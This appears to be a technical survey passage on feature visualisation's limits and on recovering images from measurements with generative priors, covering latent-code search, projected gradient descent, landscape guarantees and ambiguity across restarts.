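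A stable image may still be a poor guide to how the network handles photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared the activations that photographs of a class caused in Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, with those caused by the visualisation of that class. On the paper's scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations' similarity to the photographs stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

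They also built a network designed to produce misleading visualisations. An added classifier detected whether the input was a photograph or a visualisation in progress, and switched the unit's behaviour to match. The detector was 99.49% accurate, partly because visualisations start from noise and stay easy to tell from photographs at every step. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, while the visualisations could show almost anything.

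Better optimisation would not solve this problem. Geirhos and colleagues proved that one can infer little about a function's other values from its exact maximum and minimum, even with their locations, unless one already knows a lot about the function. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, one function might rise steadily from 0 to 1, while another stays near 0 until 0.95 and then rises sharply to 1. Both have the same minimum and maximum, but at 0.9 the first is close to 1 and the second is close to 0.

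Visualisations may still be useful. The comparison with photographs covered one visualisation method and the last layer of one network, and the proof concerns what holds for every function in a broad class, so a particular trained unit may be more predictable. Fel and colleagues asked 174 people which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more. People who had seen MACO's images did better than those who had seen images made with Olah and colleagues' method. The latter group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using visualisations, alongside dataset examples and other methods, to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

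### Recovering an image from measurements

In recovery problems, the researcher tries to reconstruct an unknown image x* from measurements y = Ax* + noise. The matrix A turns an image with n pixel values into m measurements. If m is smaller than n, many images match the measurements, so the researcher also needs to know something about what the image looks like.

Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, get this knowledge from a generator G, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a realistic image. They keep G fixed and search for the code that minimises

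‖AG(z) − y‖² + λ‖z‖².

The first term is the measurement error, and the second favours codes that are typical for the generator. Every iterate is an image that G can produce, so the method needs no projection.

The MNIST experiments used a 20-number code for each 784-pixel image, with ten random starts of 1,000 Adam steps at step size 0.01. The CelebA experiments, on celebrity photographs, used a 100-number code for each image of 12,288 values, with two starts of 500 steps at step size 0.1. In both cases, the run with the lowest measurement error was kept. A steady gradient could move each number in the code by about 10 for MNIST and 50 for CelebA. Two typical values of a code number differ by about 1.4, so these runs were long enough to cross the space, unlike some of the robustness tests with small steps.

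On MNIST, the generator-based method with 25 measurements had about the same error as Lasso with 400. Lasso is a standard method that assumes most values are zero. The generator-based method stopped improving beyond 100 measurements, and Lasso overtook it after 500.

Bora and colleagues separate three causes of error: the generator may be unable to produce the image, the measurements may contain too little information, or the search may miss the best code. With a random A and enough measurements, they prove that, with high probability,

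‖G(ẑ) − x*‖ ≤ 6D + 3N + 2s.

Here ẑ is the returned code, D is the distance from x* to the nearest image the generator can produce, N is the size of the noise, and s is how far the fit to the measurements falls short of the best possible fit. The search settings affect the bound only through s, which cannot be larger than the final mismatch ‖y − AG(ẑ)‖. A researcher can therefore tell from a small mismatch that the search has done well, whereas a failed run in a robustness test gives no such assurance.

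When the target was an image from the generator, the search recovered it almost perfectly from few measurements. For real MNIST digits, the average squared error per pixel was about 0.009 with 100 measurements, and still about 0.005 with the whole image. For CelebA, the figures were 0.028 with 500 measurements and 0.020 with the whole image. Bora and colleagues conclude that the generator's limits cause most of the error. This conclusion assumes that the search finds the best code as reliably for real images as for generated ones. If it misses better codes for real images, some of the error attributed to the generator comes from the search.

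*Tunable Latent Generative Priors for Compressed Sensing and Inverse Problems* (2026) finds that enlarging the latent code does not always help, although larger generators were expected to make better use of extra measurements. Its experiments use one generator trained to work with codes of many sizes, so the researcher can choose the size for each problem.

### Projecting onto the generator's range

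*Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using GAN Priors* (Shah and Hegde, 2018) applies PGD to the image itself. The allowed set is the generator's range, or all the images it can produce. Each iteration takes a gradient step to w = x + ηAᵀ(y − Ax), where η is the step size, and then replaces w with the nearest image in the range.

Finding that image requires another non-convex search, for the code z that minimises ‖w − G(z)‖. Shah and Hegde used 15 outer iterations of 200 inner steps each for MNIST, and 10 outer iterations of 100 inner steps each for CelebA. They started from a blank image and used no restarts. *Solving Inverse Problems with Conditional-GAN Prior via Fast Network-Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) gives Aᵀy as the other usual start. Both starting images are fixed, but the inner search still needs its own starting code.

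Shah and Hegde proved that, without noise, the measurement error shrinks by a constant factor at each outer iteration, apart from a small remainder. The factor is 1/(ηγ) − 1, where γ measures how well A keeps different generated images apart, so it is 0.25 when ηγ = 0.8. The proof assumes that every projection finds the nearest image, which the inner search cannot guarantee. The theorem also requires a limit on how much A stretches any vector, and a random matrix with far fewer measurements than pixels exceeds it. But the proof uses this limit only for differences between generated images, where it is easier to satisfy.

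In Shah and Hegde's experiments, their method had lower error than that of Bora and colleagues for the same total number of updates. However, they allowed no restarts for either method, although Bora and colleagues normally used ten on MNIST. The MNIST test also used only ten images, all from the generator's range.

In *GAN-based Projector for Faster Recovery with Convergence Guarantees in Linear Inverse Problems*, Raj, Li and Bresler (2019) trained a network to do the projection, which made recovery 60 to 80 times faster than earlier generator-based methods. Their convergence guarantee allows for an imperfect projector, and the final error is proportional to the projector's error.

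The table compares how these methods limit the search.

| Method | What the search changes | How it limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation under a fixed norm limit | Pixels | Projection, by rescaling |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Pixels | A separate smoothing step after each update |
| Olah and colleagues | Fourier coefficients | Change of variables and random transformations |
| Fel and colleagues | Fourier phases | Change of variables with fixed magnitudes |
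| Bora and colleagues | Latent code | Change of variables and a penalty on the code |
| Shah and Hegde | Image | Approximate projection onto the generator's range |
| Raj and colleagues | Image | Learned approximate projection |

### When a generator has no bad local minima

Hand and Voroninski (2017), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, showed that searching over latent codes can be much easier than the general theory of non-convex problems suggests. They assumed that the generator consists of ReLU layers without bias terms, and that its weights and the entries of A are independent draws from a normal distribution. They also assumed that there is no noise and that the true image is in the generator's range.

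Another condition is that if a layer has n units, the next must have at least a constant times n·log n. The number of measurements must also be at least a constant times k·d·log(n₁n₂…n_d), where k is the length of the code, d is the number of layers and n₁ to n_d are their sizes.

Under these conditions, with high probability, the measurement error has a downhill direction at every code outside two small regions. One surrounds the true code z* and the other −ρz*, where ρ is a positive number that approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. The zero code is a local maximum. A run could settle near −ρz*, but this failure could be recognised from its measurement error. The theorem describes the shape of the objective and does not give a step size or the number of steps a run needs.

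Trained generators do not have independent random weights, and they may also violate the size condition. The MNIST generator of Bora and colleagues had layers of 20, 500, 500 and 784 units, so the second 500-unit layer was no larger than the first. The theorem may explain their success on generated images, but it does not guarantee that success.

### Choosing one recovery or reporting several

Keeping the run with the lowest measurement error works when the measurements determine the image, but can fail when they don't. For example, suppose a generator with a single latent number z computes G(z) = (z, z²), the true signal is (0.5, 0.25), and the only measurement is the second value, 0.25. With small gradient steps, positive starting values of z lead to 0.5 and negative ones to −0.5. Both results have zero measurement error, but only z = 0.5 gives the true signal.

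Now add a second measurement, the sum of the two values, 0.75. The error becomes

(z² − 0.25)² + (z + z² − 0.75)².

Runs that start above −0.5 still reach 0.5, where the error is zero. Runs that start below −0.5 get stuck at −0.75, where the error is about 0.98. The lowest-error rule now gives the right answer, and the restart formula applies because the researcher can recognise a successful run. With only one measurement, more restarts would show that more than one input fits, but not which one is correct.

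Larger problems can also have several separate solutions. *ReGuidance* (2025) uses an image generator to fill in missing information. It reports that small changes to a good starting code gave similar images, while good codes far apart gave different but realistic ones. Reporting only one of these images would hide the ambiguity.

*Decoupled Latent Optimization of Diffusion Models for Full Waveform Inversion* (2026) measures this variation while recovering underground structure from seismic waves. For each test case, it uses 20 random latent starts, reports the average result and uses the standard deviation across runs to measure uncertainty. Across 40 test cases, places where the results varied more tended to have larger errors. A large spread is therefore a useful warning, though runs with similar results could still share an error.

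In the example with one measurement, the average of the two solutions, (0, 0.25), matches the measurement, but the generator cannot produce it. When the measurements depend non-linearly on the input, as they do for seismic waves, an average may not even match the measurements.

*Differentiable Inverse Modeling with Physics-Constrained Latent Diffusion for Heterogeneous Subsurface Parameter Fields* (2025) found less variation. It used 25 observations to reconstruct how easily water flows through the ground, with three random seeds. The reconstructions differed mainly near the boundaries between materials, and the water levels they predicted differed even less. Runs can therefore recover different inputs even when their predicted measurements closely agree. The paper attributes the stability partly to the generator, which restricts the search to plausible ground structures. That restriction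 would make the runs agree even where the observations provide little information.

A start based on the measurements can reduce variation, but it may favour one solution and does not always improve the result. In *Saving Foundation Flow-Matching Priors for Inverse Problems*, Wan, Devera and colleagues (2025) tested a method that starts from a mix of random noise and a code computed from the blurred image, and penalises codes of unusual length. On photographs of cats, these additions raised the score only from 25.01 to 25.15 decibels, where higher means closer to the original. Wan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the start, because the generator has seen almost only codes of length close to √d, where d is the number of values in the code. But the mixed start has an unusual length only if the code computed from the blurred image does.

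*Hybrid-Domain Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems via Latent Flow Matching* (2026) reports a somewhat larger gain from changing the starting point. Its method removes noise from a code in stages while matching the measurements. Starting at 80% of the full noise level instead of 100% improved the result by about 0.4 decibels, with 50 network evaluations in both cases.
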